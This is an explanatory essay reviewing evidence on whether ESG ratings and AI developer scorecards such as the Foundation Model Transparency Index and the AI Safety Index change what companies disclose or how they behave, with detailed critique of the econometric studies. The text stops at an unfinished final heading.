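# Third-party ratings as pressure on disclosure and conduct: ESG ratings and AI developer scorecards

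## What third-party ratings are and how they are meant to work

A third-party rating is a judgement of a company, published by a body that is neither the company nor its regulator. Standard and Poor's has rated corporate debt since 1916, and the Michelin guide has rated restaurants since 1926. Ratings of how companies treat the environment, their workers and the public came later. Most of these are ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings, which investors buy. Since 2023, universities and non-profit groups have also published scorecards that compare AI developers on a published list of indicators. Outsiders know less about a company than its managers do, and *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) describes the shared purpose of rating schemes as narrowing that gap, which a credible rater can do. Many raters also expect a company that scores badly to change, but whether companies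 do so is in dispute.

Much of the evidence comes from four ratings. KLD Research & Analytics, an early US rater of corporate social responsibility, began issuing annual environmental ratings in 1991. MSCI, a financial data company, sells investors ESG ratings on a scale from AAA to CCC. The university-led Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives AI developers letter grades for their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

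### Who pays, and how a list becomes a grade

Companies usually pay for their own credit ratings. But investors pay for most ESG ratings, as Pfaff and Utermarck (2026) explain in *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products*. A rater paid by investors has less to lose by being harsh, though securities regulators have worried about raters that also sell consulting.

Donors and universities support the AI scorecards. The Future of Life Institute lists more than 1,800 donations since its founding on its *Finances* page, including a large gift in 2021 from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, and says it does not accept money from Big Tech. The experts who grade for its index are volunteers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) spent a year on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* while holding positions at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Klyman joined Google in October 2025,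 after the team had finalized the scores.

A rater can be independent of the companies it grades without being neutral. The AI Safety Index grades companies partly on whether they have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and partly on whether they answered the institute's own survey. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which puts ESG raters under supervision, exempts non-profit organisations that publish their ratings free and for non-commercial purposes. Publishers of AI scorecards would therefore probably be exempt even if their grades counted as ESG ratings.

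Raters calculate their scores in very different ways. KLD's environmental rating had 14 yes-or-no items, seven strengths (such as recycling and clean energy) and seven concerns (such as hazardous waste and substantial emissions). MSCI draws on 33 "key issues" and weights them by industry, so the environment makes up 13% of a bank's rating and 47% of an electric utility's. It then places the company in one of seven bands, mostly by comparing it with its peers. The FMTI has 100 indicators worth one point each.

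For the AI Safety Index, staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven experts reads it. Each expert gives a letter grade for every domain they are qualified to judge, with no fixed weights for the indicators inside it. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the US college scale and averages them. If three reviewers give a company a B, a C and a D in one domain (3.0, 2.0 and 1.0), it scores 2.0 there, a C. Its overall grade is the mean of its six domain scores. Because each reviewer decides how to weigh the indicators, a developer cannot work out in advance how much one more disclosure will raise its score, as it can on the FMTI.

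### Disclosure and conduct

Disclosure is what a company tells outsiders about its practices. Conduct is what it does, measured where possible by something other than its own statements to the rater. A chemical company that publishes an emissions policy has disclosed something, and if it then emits less, its conduct has changed. For an AI developer, the equivalent disclosure is a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, and the equivalent change in conduct is delaying a release because of that framework. Either can happen without the other. A developer might hold back a model without telling anyone, or publish thresholds that don't commit it to anything. The Future of Life Institute criticized xAI for the latter in July 2026, saying it found no procedure connecting a breach of the company's thresholds to a decision about deployment.

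The FMTI deliberately measures only disclosure. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's founders, explained that a company that reported paying its workers less than a living wage would still earn the point. Bommasani called transparency a first step towards responsible conduct.

The AI Safety Index is meant to assess developers' conduct, but it relies largely on what they disclose. Its publisher acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A developer can therefore raise its grade by acting more carefully or by disclosing more.

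Researchers who study pollution have a better measure of conduct. US facilities must report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to a government register, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), whether or not anybody rates them. Chatterji and Toffel used TRI figures as one measure of conduct and a count of penalties for breaking environmental law as another. Companies still compile the TRI figures themselves, but they do so to meet a legal duty rather than to inform a rater. The AI Safety Index has no equivalent data for some of the most important practices. For example, it could not assess how much developers spend on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

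### How a rating could move a company

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". In Chatterji and Toffel's account, a company depends on others regarding its behaviour as proper, a poor rating threatens that standing, and managers act to restore it. This pressure works only if people whose opinion the managers value see the grade and believe it. The press can help, as when Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July grades to a general readership. The company must also look worse than its peers, since a bad grade does not single it out if the whole industry has one. The largest American developers rank in the middle of the FMTI, which suggests to Wan and colleagues that big companies want to avoid the lowest ranks but have little reason to reach the highest. If that is right,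 reputational pressure has little effect once a company has left the bottom.

Ratings can influence where investors put their money. When KLD downgraded Coca-Cola in 2006, the pension manager TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of the company's stock. Some borrowers have also signed loans on which the interest rate falls as their ESG rating rises. This financial pressure works only if a company needs outside funds and enough capital follows the rating to change what the company pays for them. The rating must also track the conduct that people want to change, which many ESG ratings are not designed to do. MSCI says its ratings measure a company's resilience to financially material risks, and expressly not corporate "goodness". A company can therefore improve such a rating by protecting its profits better, even if people living near its factories do not benefit.

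To put pressure on a company, customers need a rating of the product they are buying, an alternative about as good, and enough concern to switch. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index for customers on 1 December. It measures how reliably AI models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Because it rates models, buyers can learn little from it about how the developer governs itself. Companies that sell mainly to businesses score higher on the FMTI than those that sell to consumers, which is consistent with customer pressure, but business buyers may well demand documentation with or without an index.

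Staff are a less obvious audience for ratings, because they already know more about their employer than most raters do. Ratings could more plausibly influence people deciding whether to join. Either group can put pressure on a company over a grade only if its members are hard to replace and are willing to turn down an offer, protest or leave because of it.

A rating can also affect companies by influencing the law. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 FMTI informed the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. Bommasani described the researchers' role as enabling "other actors with greater teeth". For this to work, an official with the power to act has to read the rating, trust it and turn an indicator into a legal requirement. That requirement then applies to companies regardless of their rating.

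The last route needs no outside pressure, because managers may learn from a rating where their company lags. For this to work, the rating must be specific enough to act on and contain information managers didn't already have, and the company must be able to afford the remedy. Chatterji and Toffel expected the largest improvements at poorly rated companies with high emissions relative to sales, since these companies can copy technology that the leaders already use, while a company near zero pollution faces expensive choices. For the same reason, a rating might improve conduct most at the worst performers and have little effect on the best.

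### Separating a rating's effect from everything else

Suppose a rater gives a group of factories poor marks, and their average emissions then fall from 100 tonnes a year to 70. A before-and-after comparison counts all 30 tonnes as the rating's effect, including any reduction that would have happened without it. Part of the fall may be due to industry-wide changes, such as cheaper filters or a stricter law. Part may be mean reversion, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. For example, a factory that normally emits 80 tonnes may emit 100 in a year with a bad leak and receive a poor rating. Its emissions can return to 80 the next year even if no manager reads the report.

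Difference-in-differences removes the shared trend. It compares the change in a treated group with the change over the same period in an untreated one:

| Average emissions (tonnes a year) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly rated factories | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Unrated factories | 80 | 65 | −15 |

The estimate is (70 − 100) − (65 − 80) = −15. Emissions fell by 30 tonnes in the rated group and by 15 tonnes in the unrated group, so only the remaining 15 tonnes can be attributed to the rating. The groups need not start at the same level, but the method assumes that without the rating both would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe this, though researchers can check whether emissions in the two groups changed by similar amounts before the rating.

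KLD extended its coverage to many more US companies in 2001 and again in 2003, for reasons unrelated to how those companies behaved, which created good conditions for such a study. Chatterji and Toffel followed 653 companies from 1999 to 2004 and compared the newly rated ones with those that KLD never rated in that period, which faced the same new technologies and regulations. Between 1999 and 2000, before any of them had a rating, emissions relative to sales changed at statistically indistinguishable rates across the groups. Penalties were already falling faster at the companies KLD was about to rate, which suggests the groups may not have been comparable, but the difference was no longer detectable after the researchers dropped seven outliers. Two years of earlier data also give only one change per group, too little to judge a trend reliably.

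The procedure may not remove the effect of mean reversion. If the poorly rated factories had an unusually bad year and the unrated ones did not, the gap between them will shrink whatever the rater does. Researchers can address this by choosing unrated factories that looked equally bad at the start. Chatterji and Toffel come close to this in their second test, where they compare poorly rated companies that had high emissions for their industry only with unrated companies that also did. They use a two-year average to decide which companies had high emissions.

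Difference-in-differences can also miss real effects of ratings. If a rating helps bring about a law that changes both rated and unrated companies, that change cancels out in the comparison between the two groups. The same happens when unrated companies clean up because they expect to be rated next.

The criteria used in AI scorecards have changed over time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and set stricter standards for several others. The drop in the average score from 2024 therefore reflects changes in the test as well as changes at the companies.

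### Where the positions part

Chatterji and Toffel's work supports the view that poor ratings prompt real improvement, at least where improving costs little. A more suspicious view is that companies practise ratings management, raising their score without changing the conduct it is meant to measure. Both views assume reactivity, the tendency of people and organisations to change because they are being measured. They differ on whether conduct, such as a company's emissions or an AI developer's decision to delay a release, changes along with the published grade. Only a measure of conduct independent of the rating can settle that.

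A third view is that raters disagree too much to exert any pressure. In early 2026 Goldman Sachs had an ESG score of 84 out of 100 from the data company LSEG and 44 out of 100 from S&P Global. The two scales are built differently, but a manager who wants to know whether the bank has a problem gets no clear answer from them. This view would be weaker if poorly rated companies improved more than similar unrated ones even while raters disagreed. Those who believe in ratings have to show that at least one rater's verdict matters enough for managers to act on it. That depends on whether a bad grade hurts the company, because otherwise managers have little reason to spend money on better conduct, or even on a better-looking score.

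## The case that a poor rating makes a firm improve

The strongest version of this argument is that a company will pollute less after a poor rating if it can do so cheaply and if somebody with power over it, such as a regulator or a customer who can buy elsewhere, might act on the rating.

Many companies have cheap fixes they could make. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley 2015) gives examples from companies' reports to the TRI. An electronics manufacturer released less lead after it began replacing its solder plating baths every 24 months instead of every 18. An electrical equipment maker lowered its margin of error in cutting copper wire from 10% to 7%, and a chemicals company had shift supervisors look for leaks every four hours. Changes like these can reduce emissions within a year or two of a bad rating, and managers might leave them undone for years if nobody outside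 the company asks.

A poor environmental rating can lead a firm to improve even if the people who react to it don't care about the environment. An investor may see it as a warning of clean-up costs, outdated equipment or protests. The rating doesn't even have to be accurate, as long as managers believe that cleaner operations will earn a better one.

### What happened when KLD rated more companies

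The main evidence comes from the study that became Chatterji and Toffel's *How firms respond to being rated* (2010). KLD expanded its ratings to the Russell 1000, an index of the largest US public companies, in 2001 and to the Russell 2000, the next 2,000 by size, in 2003. Companies could neither volunteer nor refuse. If they could have volunteered, those already planning to clean up might have asked for ratings, and their later improvement would have been weak evidence that the rating caused it.

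Chatterji and Toffel sorted the newly rated companies by their first rating. They called it poor if KLD listed at least one environmental concern and no strengths. All other rated companies went into a "mixed or good" group, including those with neither strengths nor concerns. The researchers then estimated this equation:

Y_it = β₁(Rated_it × Poor_i) + β₂(Rated_it × MixedOrGood_i) + β₃X_it + γ_t + α_i + v_it

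Y_it is the natural logarithm of company i's toxic emissions in year t, in pounds, plus 1. Rated_it equals 1 in years when KLD rated the company and 0 otherwise. Poor_i equals 1 if the company's first rating was poor. Their product switches from 0 to 1 when a company receives a poor rating, and stays at 0 for a company that KLD never rated. X_it is the company's assets, revenue, employees and number of facilities reporting to the TRI. γ_t captures anything that affected all companies in a given year, such as a new technology. α_i captures whatever stayed constant at a company, such as its location, and v_it is the unexplained remainder.

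β₁ is the change in a company's emissions after a poor rating, minus the change at companies KLD never rated, controlling for size. If poor ratings prompt improvement, β₁ should be negative and lower than β₂, the equivalent figure for companies with better ratings.

Both predictions held. In a draft from May 2008, with 653 companies, Chatterji and Toffel estimated β₁ at −0.64 (p = 0.01), and poorly rated companies also reduced their emissions significantly more than better-rated ones. A revised draft that August, with 598 companies, gave these estimates for poorly rated companies:

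| Poorly rated companies | Extra change in log emissions | Nominal percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.66 | −48% |
| In highly regulated industries | −1.03 | −64% |
| In less regulated industries | No detectable effect | |
| Less efficient | −0.77 | −54% |
| More efficient | No detectable effect | |

A company counts as "less efficient" here if its emissions relative to its revenue were above its industry's median in 1999 and 2000. The highly regulated industries include mining, paper, chemicals, oil refining, metals and utilities. Sharkey and Bromley describe the published article's main finding in the same terms: newly rated companies with poor ratings reduced their emissions more than unrated or better-rated companies did.

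The result for less efficient companies fits the idea that ratings work where fixes are cheap. It is more surprising that the effect appeared in regulated industries, where companies already faced close official scrutiny, because people sometimes propose ratings as a substitute for regulation. A substitute should have the most effect where regulators do little, since companies there probably have more left to clean up. A bad rating may worry managers more when they also have to deal with inspectors, or when their investors know that a legal problem could be expensive.

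Neither split proves that the groups differ, because a study can find an effect in one group and miss an effect of the same size in another if the second estimate is too imprecise.

### How much emissions fell

The estimate of −0.66 is a change in log emissions. Since e^−0.66 is about 0.52, it implies that emissions at poorly rated companies fell by 48% relative to unrated ones. Chatterji and Toffel describe the same effect as one-sixth of a standard deviation, which sounds far smaller because emissions vary so widely between companies. The standard deviation of log emissions in the May draft is 4.22, so a company one standard deviation above another emits 68 times as much. Halving a company's emissions is a small change on that scale, but it would still matter a great deal to people living nearby.

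The 48% figure has a more serious problem. The logarithm of zero does not exist, so researchers who want to keep companies with no reported emissions often add 1 to every figure before taking logs. This makes little difference to a large polluter. But it makes the result for a company that moves to or from zero depend on the unit of measurement:

| Change in emissions | Change in log(1 + pounds) | Change in log(1 + thousands of pounds) |
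|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 500,000 pounds | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1,000 to 0 pounds | −6.91 | −0.69 |

Suppose one company in a group of ten cuts its emissions from 1,000 pounds to zero and the other nine, all much larger, do not change. Total pollution hardly changes. But the average change is −0.69 when emissions are measured in pounds, which looks like a halving, and −0.07, or a drop of about 7%, when they are measured in thousands of pounds.

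This is a general problem with log(1 + y) and similar formulas. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) proves that if a treatment changes whether an outcome is zero, a suitable choice of units can give the estimated effect any size. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) show in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* that such regressions can even have the wrong sign. They recommend a Poisson model, which can handle zeros without adding anything to them.

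How much this matters for the KLD study depends on how many companies moved to or from zero, and whether poorly rated ones did so more often. Some may have dropped to zero without becoming much cleaner, because a facility has to report a chemical to the TRI only if it uses more than a threshold amount. A small reduction in use could therefore remove its emissions of that chemical from the register. Without a count of such cases, the 48% is not a reliable estimate of how much less the companies polluted.

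Data on penalties avoid this difficulty because regulators impose them, so a company cannot lower the number just by changing what it writes in its emissions report. Chatterji and Toffel used a count model to analyze each company's penalties under nine federal environmental laws. After a poor rating, a company's penalty rate fell by 43% relative to never-rated companies, and the relative fall was 48% among less efficient companies. The number of penalties still depends on how often inspectors visit and what they choose to punish.

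### Whether the rating caused the fall

KLD's expansion determined which companies received a rating, but not which of them received a bad one. Ideally, the study would compare poorly rated companies with unrated ones that KLD would have rated poorly. But its unrated group also includes clean companies, and dirty and clean companies may change differently even without ratings.

The checks on earlier trends are somewhat reassuring about this, but for emissions they are less reassuring than the similar averages suggest. Chatterji and Toffel compared percentage changes in emissions relative to sales, while their main equation models the log of total emissions. A percentage change can't be calculated for a company that started at zero emissions, so the check could not include the companies that pose the biggest problem for the main estimate.

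Mean reversion is also hard to rule out, because one unusually bad year could produce "substantial emissions" or "regulatory problems", both of which are on KLD's list of concerns. This is a particular worry for penalties, which can jump after one bad inspection and then return to normal.

Among less efficient companies, those with poor ratings improved more than those with better ratings or no rating, and the latter two groups did not detectably differ. If the companies had only been drifting back towards the average, all three groups should have improved by about the same amount. But a company may have had a bad year in 2001 or 2002, after the two years used to classify it as inefficient, and this comparison would not remove the effect of its recovery.

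Other pressures may also explain the improvement, as the paper acknowledges. KLD's analysts read regulatory filings, news stories and reports from campaign groups. A chemical spill that led them to record a concern might also have brought lawsuits, protests and a visit from the regulator. The company would then have had good reasons to clean up whether or not KLD rated it. Unrated companies without a spill would not have faced the same pressure, so comparing the two groups would wrongly attribute the effects of the spill to the rating.

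The emissions measure adds up pounds of every listed chemical without weighting them by toxicity, so a company could appear to improve by replacing a large amount of a mild chemical with a smaller amount of a dangerous one. It also includes waste that the company produced or sent elsewhere, not just what it released.

Finally, because the data end in 2004, companies that KLD first rated in 2003 appear for at most two years afterwards. That is long enough for a company to fix a simple problem, but too short to show whether the improvement lasted. The sample also consists of small and medium-sized public companies, because KLD had been rating the largest ones since 1991. Larger companies might respond differently, since they may have more to lose from bad publicity but are also more used to it.

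### When a company's peers have ratings too

Sharkey and Bromley used the same expansion to ask whether a company responds to other companies' ratings as well as its own. Ratings of its competitors give customers and investors more alternatives to a poorly rated company and show managers whom to copy. Even an unrated company might respond, because its managers hear about new practices at trade associations or expect KLD to rate the company next. Sharkey and Bromley compare this with employers who raise wages to discourage workers from forming a union.

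Their sample covered 252 companies from 2000 to 2004. They identified each company's peers by comparing the product descriptions in companies' annual filings, and calculated what share of those peers KLD had rated in the previous year. They then tested whether a company's emissions fell as that share rose, controlling for its size, its own rating and changes in its peers' emissions. The last control matters because a new technology could make a whole industry cleaner just as KLD was rating more of it.

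On average, a one-point increase in the percentage of peers with ratings went with 6.6% lower emissions. The relationship was confined to rated companies. Among unrated ones it was close to zero (p = 0.60). Dividing the companies by how regulated and how competitive their industries were produced a more complicated pattern:

| Change in emissions as more peers have ratings | Less regulated | Highly regulated | Less competitive | More competitive |
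|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly rated companies | None detected | Fall | None detected | Fall |
| Better-rated companies | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Unrated companies | None detected | Fall | None detected | None detected |

Poorly rated companies responded to their peers' ratings only where they faced close regulation or strong competition. This supports the view that a bad rating changes a company's behavior only when somebody can punish the company for it. Unrated companies responded only in highly regulated industries. If this effect on unrated companies is real, Chatterji and Toffel probably underestimated the effect of ratings in those industries, since some of their unrated companies were cleaning up too.

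The evidence for the spillover is weak. Sharkey and Bromley looked for it in four settings and found a significant effect in one (p = 0.02). They had not predicted that it would appear only under heavy regulation. They also couldn't assign ratings at random, and they present the differences between industries as preliminary.

Other results fit poorly with the view that poor ratings in particular prompt improvement. In this sample, companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings reduced their emissions at least as much as poorly rated ones. The estimates were −2.58 log points for the better-rated group and −1.79 for the poorly rated group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Most of the better-rated group had neutral ratings, with neither strengths nor concerns. Perhaps managers respond to being watched, and the grade itself matters less than Chatterji and Toffel thought.

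A difference in method could also explain the disagreement. Chatterji and Toffel allowed emissions to change by a different amount each year. Sharkey and Bromley assumed a steady annual trend because their model could not separate the effects of KLD's 2001 and 2003 expansions from other changes in those years. If something else reduced emissions across industry in one of those years, Sharkey and Bromley's method could attribute part of the fall to the ratings. They checked that the decline was roughly steady, which makes this less likely.

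These estimates are so large that they are hard to believe. Taken literally, −2.58 log points is a fall of 92%, and that estimate comes from a model that leaves out peers' ratings. Another model in the study includes them, and it implies that a poorly rated company would cut its emissions by 96% if the share of its peers with ratings rose by 20 percentage points. This study also used log(1 + pounds), and its sample ranges from companies reporting nothing to one reporting more than 150 million pounds. A likely reason for such extreme figures is that some companies' reported emissions fell to zero.

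Poor ratings were also rare. They made up 8% of the yearly observations, or about 70, and the researchers then divided these by industry. In competitive markets, contrary to the general pattern, poorly rated companies with an average share of rated peers increased their emissions relative to unrated ones. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that these companies may have chosen to concentrate on competing and neglect the environment. In highly regulated industries, the estimates imply that a poorly rated company does better than an unrated one only when about 46% or more of its peers have ratings, well above the sample average of 26%. With so few poor ratings, neither estimate is precise, but they make it harder to say that regulation reliably strengthens the effect of a poor rating.

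Companies might also have misreported their emissions, although regulators can fine them for false figures. Sharkey and Bromley reasoned that lying is riskier where inspections are common, so if the reported reductions were false, they should be smaller in states with many inspections. They found no such pattern. But they used the state where a company had its headquarters, which may not be where its factories were, and inspection rates from 2009, five years after their emissions data end. The margin of error was also so wide that the test could have missed a good deal of misreporting.

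### Indonesia's colour ratings

Indonesia provides evidence from a very different setting, although the rater there was the government. In June 1995 its environmental agency launched PROPER, which rated factories on water pollution using five colours. Black meant that a factory had made almost no effort to control its pollution, and red that it had made some effort but failed to meet legal standards. Blue meant that it complied. Green and gold were for factories that went further, though none earned gold in the first three years. The agency privately told 187 factories their ratings and warned them that they had six months to improve before it published the results in December.

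According to Development Asia's *Reducing Upstream Waste through Public Disclosure*, the share of companies in the pilot that met the standards rose from 35% in June 1995 to 51% in March 1997. Some of them might have improved anyway, so García López, Sterner and Afsah (2004), in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, compared participating factories with others outside the programme. They estimated that PROPER reduced two standard measures of organic pollution in waste water by about 32%. The response began immediately and was strongest among factories that had been breaking the rules, much as in the American results for less efficient companies.

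The comparison is imperfect because the agency chose major polluters, which may have had more room to improve than the factories outside the programme. Another weakness is that the researchers measured the concentration of pollution in waste water, which a factory can lower by using more water without putting any less pollution into the river.

Publicity may not have been the main reason for the improvement. The agency gave each factory a one-page checklist of its environmental performance, and managers said in a survey that it made them aware of problems at their plants. Afsah, Blackman and Ratunanda (2004) concluded from survey data in *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?* that giving managers better information was a key way PROPER reduced pollution. A confidential report might have achieved some of the same reduction.

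PROPER carried no formal penalties. Its only incentives came from publicity, according to *Which Firms are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Schemes for Pollution Control?* (2009). But when the environmental agency gave a factory a red or black rating, it publicly stated that the factory was failing to meet legal standards. García López and colleagues point out that collecting such information also signals that the authorities are becoming more serious. A manager could reasonably have expected enforcement to follow, a threat that a private rater like KLD cannot make on its own.

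## The case that firms improve the score and leave conduct alone

A poor rating gives managers a reason to raise the score, and cleaner operations are only one way to do that. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) examined how American law schools responded to the annual U.S. News & World Report rankings. A school's rank depended partly on the median admission-test score of its full-time students, so some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, where their results didn't count. Suppose a school admits five students with scores of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170, for a median of 160. If the two with the lowest scores enrol part-time, the median of the other three is 165, although the school has admitted the same five people.

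Espeland and Sauder describe two mechanisms behind this kind of reactivity. The first is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which applicants treat a small difference in rank as a real difference in quality, so the higher-ranked school attracts better applicants and eventually becomes better. The second is commensuration, or turning many different qualities into a single number. People then compare schools on that number and pay less attention to whatever the formula leaves out. Schools also spent substantial sums on their rank, for example on scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Their conduct changed to suit the formula, which may have little to do with teaching law well.

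Companies can similarly improve their ESG ratings without changing their conduct, because many of the criteria are based on whether a company has a policy rather than on what happens at its sites.

### When a rater changes its weights

Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, looked for ratings management at 300 companies that the ESG rater Sustainalytics covered every month from August 2009 to September 2019. Sustainalytics scored each company from 0 to 100 on about 60 criteria, such as whether it had a human rights policy. The company's rating was a weighted average of these scores, and Sustainalytics changed the weights from time to time. When a criterion's weight goes up, a company that cares about its rating has more reason to do well on it.

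The researchers estimated this equation:

Score_ict = α + β × Weight_ict + (the weights one month earlier and one month later) + F_ic + F_it + F_ct + ε_ict

Here i is the company, c the criterion and t the month. The three F terms are fixed effects, which remove other reasons why a score might be high:

| Fixed effect | What it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company and criterion (F_ic) | A company's usual score on that criterion | It has always had a strict bribery policy |
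| Company and month (F_it) | Anything that moved all of a company's scores that month | A new chief executive takes ESG more seriously |
| Criterion and month (F_ct) | Anything that moved all companies' scores on that criterion that month | Many companies appoint more women to their boards |

After these adjustments, β shows whether a company scored unusually high on a criterion that had an unusually high weight, compared with its other scores and with other companies' scores on the same criterion. This comparison is possible only because Sustainalytics weighted the same criterion differently for different companies.

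Cornaggia and Cornaggia estimated that when the weight rose by one percentage point, the score rose by 0.90 points in the same month (β = 0.90, standard error 0.43). They call this about 14% of a typical change, but their "typical change" of 6.56 points is the standard deviation of monthly changes, and at least 80% of scores did not change in a given month. Many criteria work like yes-or-no questions, and 0 and 100 are the most common scores. An average gain of 0.9 points could therefore mean that about one company in 110 went from 0 to 100 while the other companies' scores stayed the same.

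Scores did not fall when weights fell. This is consistent with companies responding to the weights, since a company has little reason to withdraw a policy just because it counts for less. The relationship between weights and scores was clearest for environmental and social criteria. The estimate for governance was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

The result is weaker than its nearly 1.8 million observations suggest. When the researchers related changes in scores to changes in weights, the estimate for weight increases was 0.33 and significant only at the 10% level. The main equation also has negative estimates for the weights one month earlier (−0.38) and one month later (−0.44). If a weight rises by one point and stays there, these and the same-month estimate add up to 0.08, so the gain almost disappears within a month. Weights change so rarely that it is hard to separate the three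 estimates, and the gain may well last, but the equation is better evidence of a jump than of a permanent improvement.

### Looking for real change

A company can't redesign a factory in a month, so the speed of the response is a reason to doubt that conduct improved. Cornaggia and Cornaggia checked the scores against two outside records: RepRisk, which collects news reports of companies' involvement in environmental, social and governance incidents, and the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). They split each score into a part that the criterion's weight could predict and a remainder. If companies had really improved where Sustainalytics put more weight, a higher predicted part should have been followed by fewer incidents over the next 12 months and lower toxic releases over the next two years.

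The researchers found no relationship with incidents, even after giving more weight to severe or widely reported ones. They found almost none with toxic chemicals. The amounts treated and the amounts transferred off-site were slightly smaller two years later, by 0.003 and 0.005 standard deviations, but only when the researchers restricted the test to criteria about performance.

These tests could have missed a modest improvement. The estimates for a company's total toxic releases were negative in the same year, the next year and the year after, though none was distinguishable from zero. The same-year estimate was −0.0063 standard deviations. One standard deviation is 5.3 million pounds, so the estimate amounts to a reduction of about 33,000 pounds, or 3.5% of the average company's releases. A real reduction of that size would be worth having, but the test can't distinguish it from no reduction.

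The TRI is also a poor check on many of the criteria. For example, Sustainalytics asked some companies about organic products and about programmes to make their suppliers greener. A company could make real progress on both without changing its own toxic releases.

Another limitation is that the study tested only a small incentive. The average criterion had a weight of 1.6%, so a company that went from 0 to 100 on it would gain 1.6 points on its overall rating. Raising the weight by one percentage point would add one more point to that gain. No manager would rebuild a plant for that, but one might well ask the legal department to write a short policy. The study therefore can't show how companies would respond to a bad overall grade. KLD's first ratings are closer to that case, and the companies it rated poorly then reported lower emissions.

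### Why written policies move first

Cornaggia and Cornaggia sorted the criteria into preparedness, disclosure and performance. Preparedness covers policies and programmes, such as a policy on money laundering. Performance covers results, such as carbon intensity or staff turnover. Scores responded most strongly to weights on the preparedness criteria. A company can write a policy within days of learning that it counts, but reducing staff turnover takes much longer and may not succeed.

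Companies could also learn what was missing, because Sustainalytics sent them a draft of each rating before publishing it and asked for corrections and new information. Its head of research, Simon MacMahon, has written that new information doesn't always change a rating, but that people inside companies "forcefully argue for their point of view". The response was generally larger at companies with more of their shares held by ESG funds and at those with more of their sales in Europe, where customers care more about such ratings. The researchers say the pattern for ESG funds is not stark.

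But scores might also have moved because Sustainalytics changed how it measured a criterion when it changed the weight. Cornaggia and Cornaggia reply that a new measurement method should raise some scores and lower others, whereas they found that scores tended to rise. The fixed effect for criterion and month also controls for any measurement change that affected all companies equally.

This reply is good but incomplete. If Sustainalytics tells its analysts that water policies now matter more for drinks companies, they may search harder for such policies and find some they had overlooked. Scores would mostly rise, and only at the companies whose weights had risen, even though those companies had done and written nothing new. Records of what each company sent to Sustainalytics during the feedback stage could show which explanation is right, but the study did not use any.

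Scores can rise without any effort by the company. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation of 155 upgrades by MSCI, which concluded that up to half of the companies owed their upgrade to changes in MSCI's method. There is less reason to think that Sustainalytics chose its criteria to please companies, since they averaged 61.5 points on the criteria it dropped and 47.6 on those it introduced.

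### When silence began to cost points

The weight changes at Sustainalytics were small. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) studies a much larger change at Refinitiv, a rater that is now part of LSEG. Refinitiv relies on public information, and until April 2020 it gave a company half a point on a yes-or-no item if it found no answer. Then it began to give zero. In a simplified example with ten such items, a company that reports four policies and says nothing about the other six would get 4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7 points under the old rule and 4 under the new one.

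Kiesel and Schnitzler downloaded scores for the same companies and the same financial year in February and September 2020. The difference came from the new scoring method, not from anything the companies did in between. About 86% of companies lost points, and the average score fell by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale. Some companies lost as many as 25 points, while the best disclosers gained up to 10.

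The researchers then followed 6,149 companies up to 2023. For every extra point a company had lost in the revision, it later regained about 0.26 points relative to the others. Much of the recovery came from better reporting. Among companies that lost more than ten points, about 40% had published a sustainability report before the revision, and more than 80% had done so two years after it. The share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60% by 2022. These steps are inexpensive and raise scores considerably. Companies that began to publish a sustainability report scored almost ten points higher afterwards, which is more than the average company lost in the revision.

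Carbon emissions showed no such catching up. The companies whose scores rose in the revision cut their emissions relative to revenue the most. They also had more to cut, since their direct emissions relative to revenue in 2018 were about two-thirds higher than the downgraded companies'. So the comparison is a little unfair to the downgraded companies, but it gives no sign that losing points led them to pollute less.

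Like Cornaggia and Cornaggia, Kiesel and Schnitzler found that companies improved their paperwork and procedures, but found little evidence that they polluted less. The two studies differ on whether the rater was responsible. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that scores moved in the same month that Sustainalytics changed a weight. Kiesel and Schnitzler found that the companies Refinitiv later marked down had already begun to catch up in 2019 and did not improve any faster in 2020. These companies had initially disclosed the least, and many companies were starting to publish sustainability reports in those years anyway. Kiesel and Schnitzler therefore don't claim that the revision caused the improvement.

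They also found that companies that lost points at Refinitiv later improved their scores at S&P Global too, by about 0.12 points for every point lost. At S&P Global the catching up did not start until 2020, which makes it somewhat more likely that Refinitiv's revision played a part. Private lobbying of a single rater would not explain this improvement, because a manager who talks a Sustainalytics analyst into a higher score has no effect on S&P Global. But every rater can read a published report, as can investors, journalists and campaigners. If the revision did prompt some such reports, it improved disclosure, as Refinitiv intended, even if conduct stayed the same.

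### Promises and results

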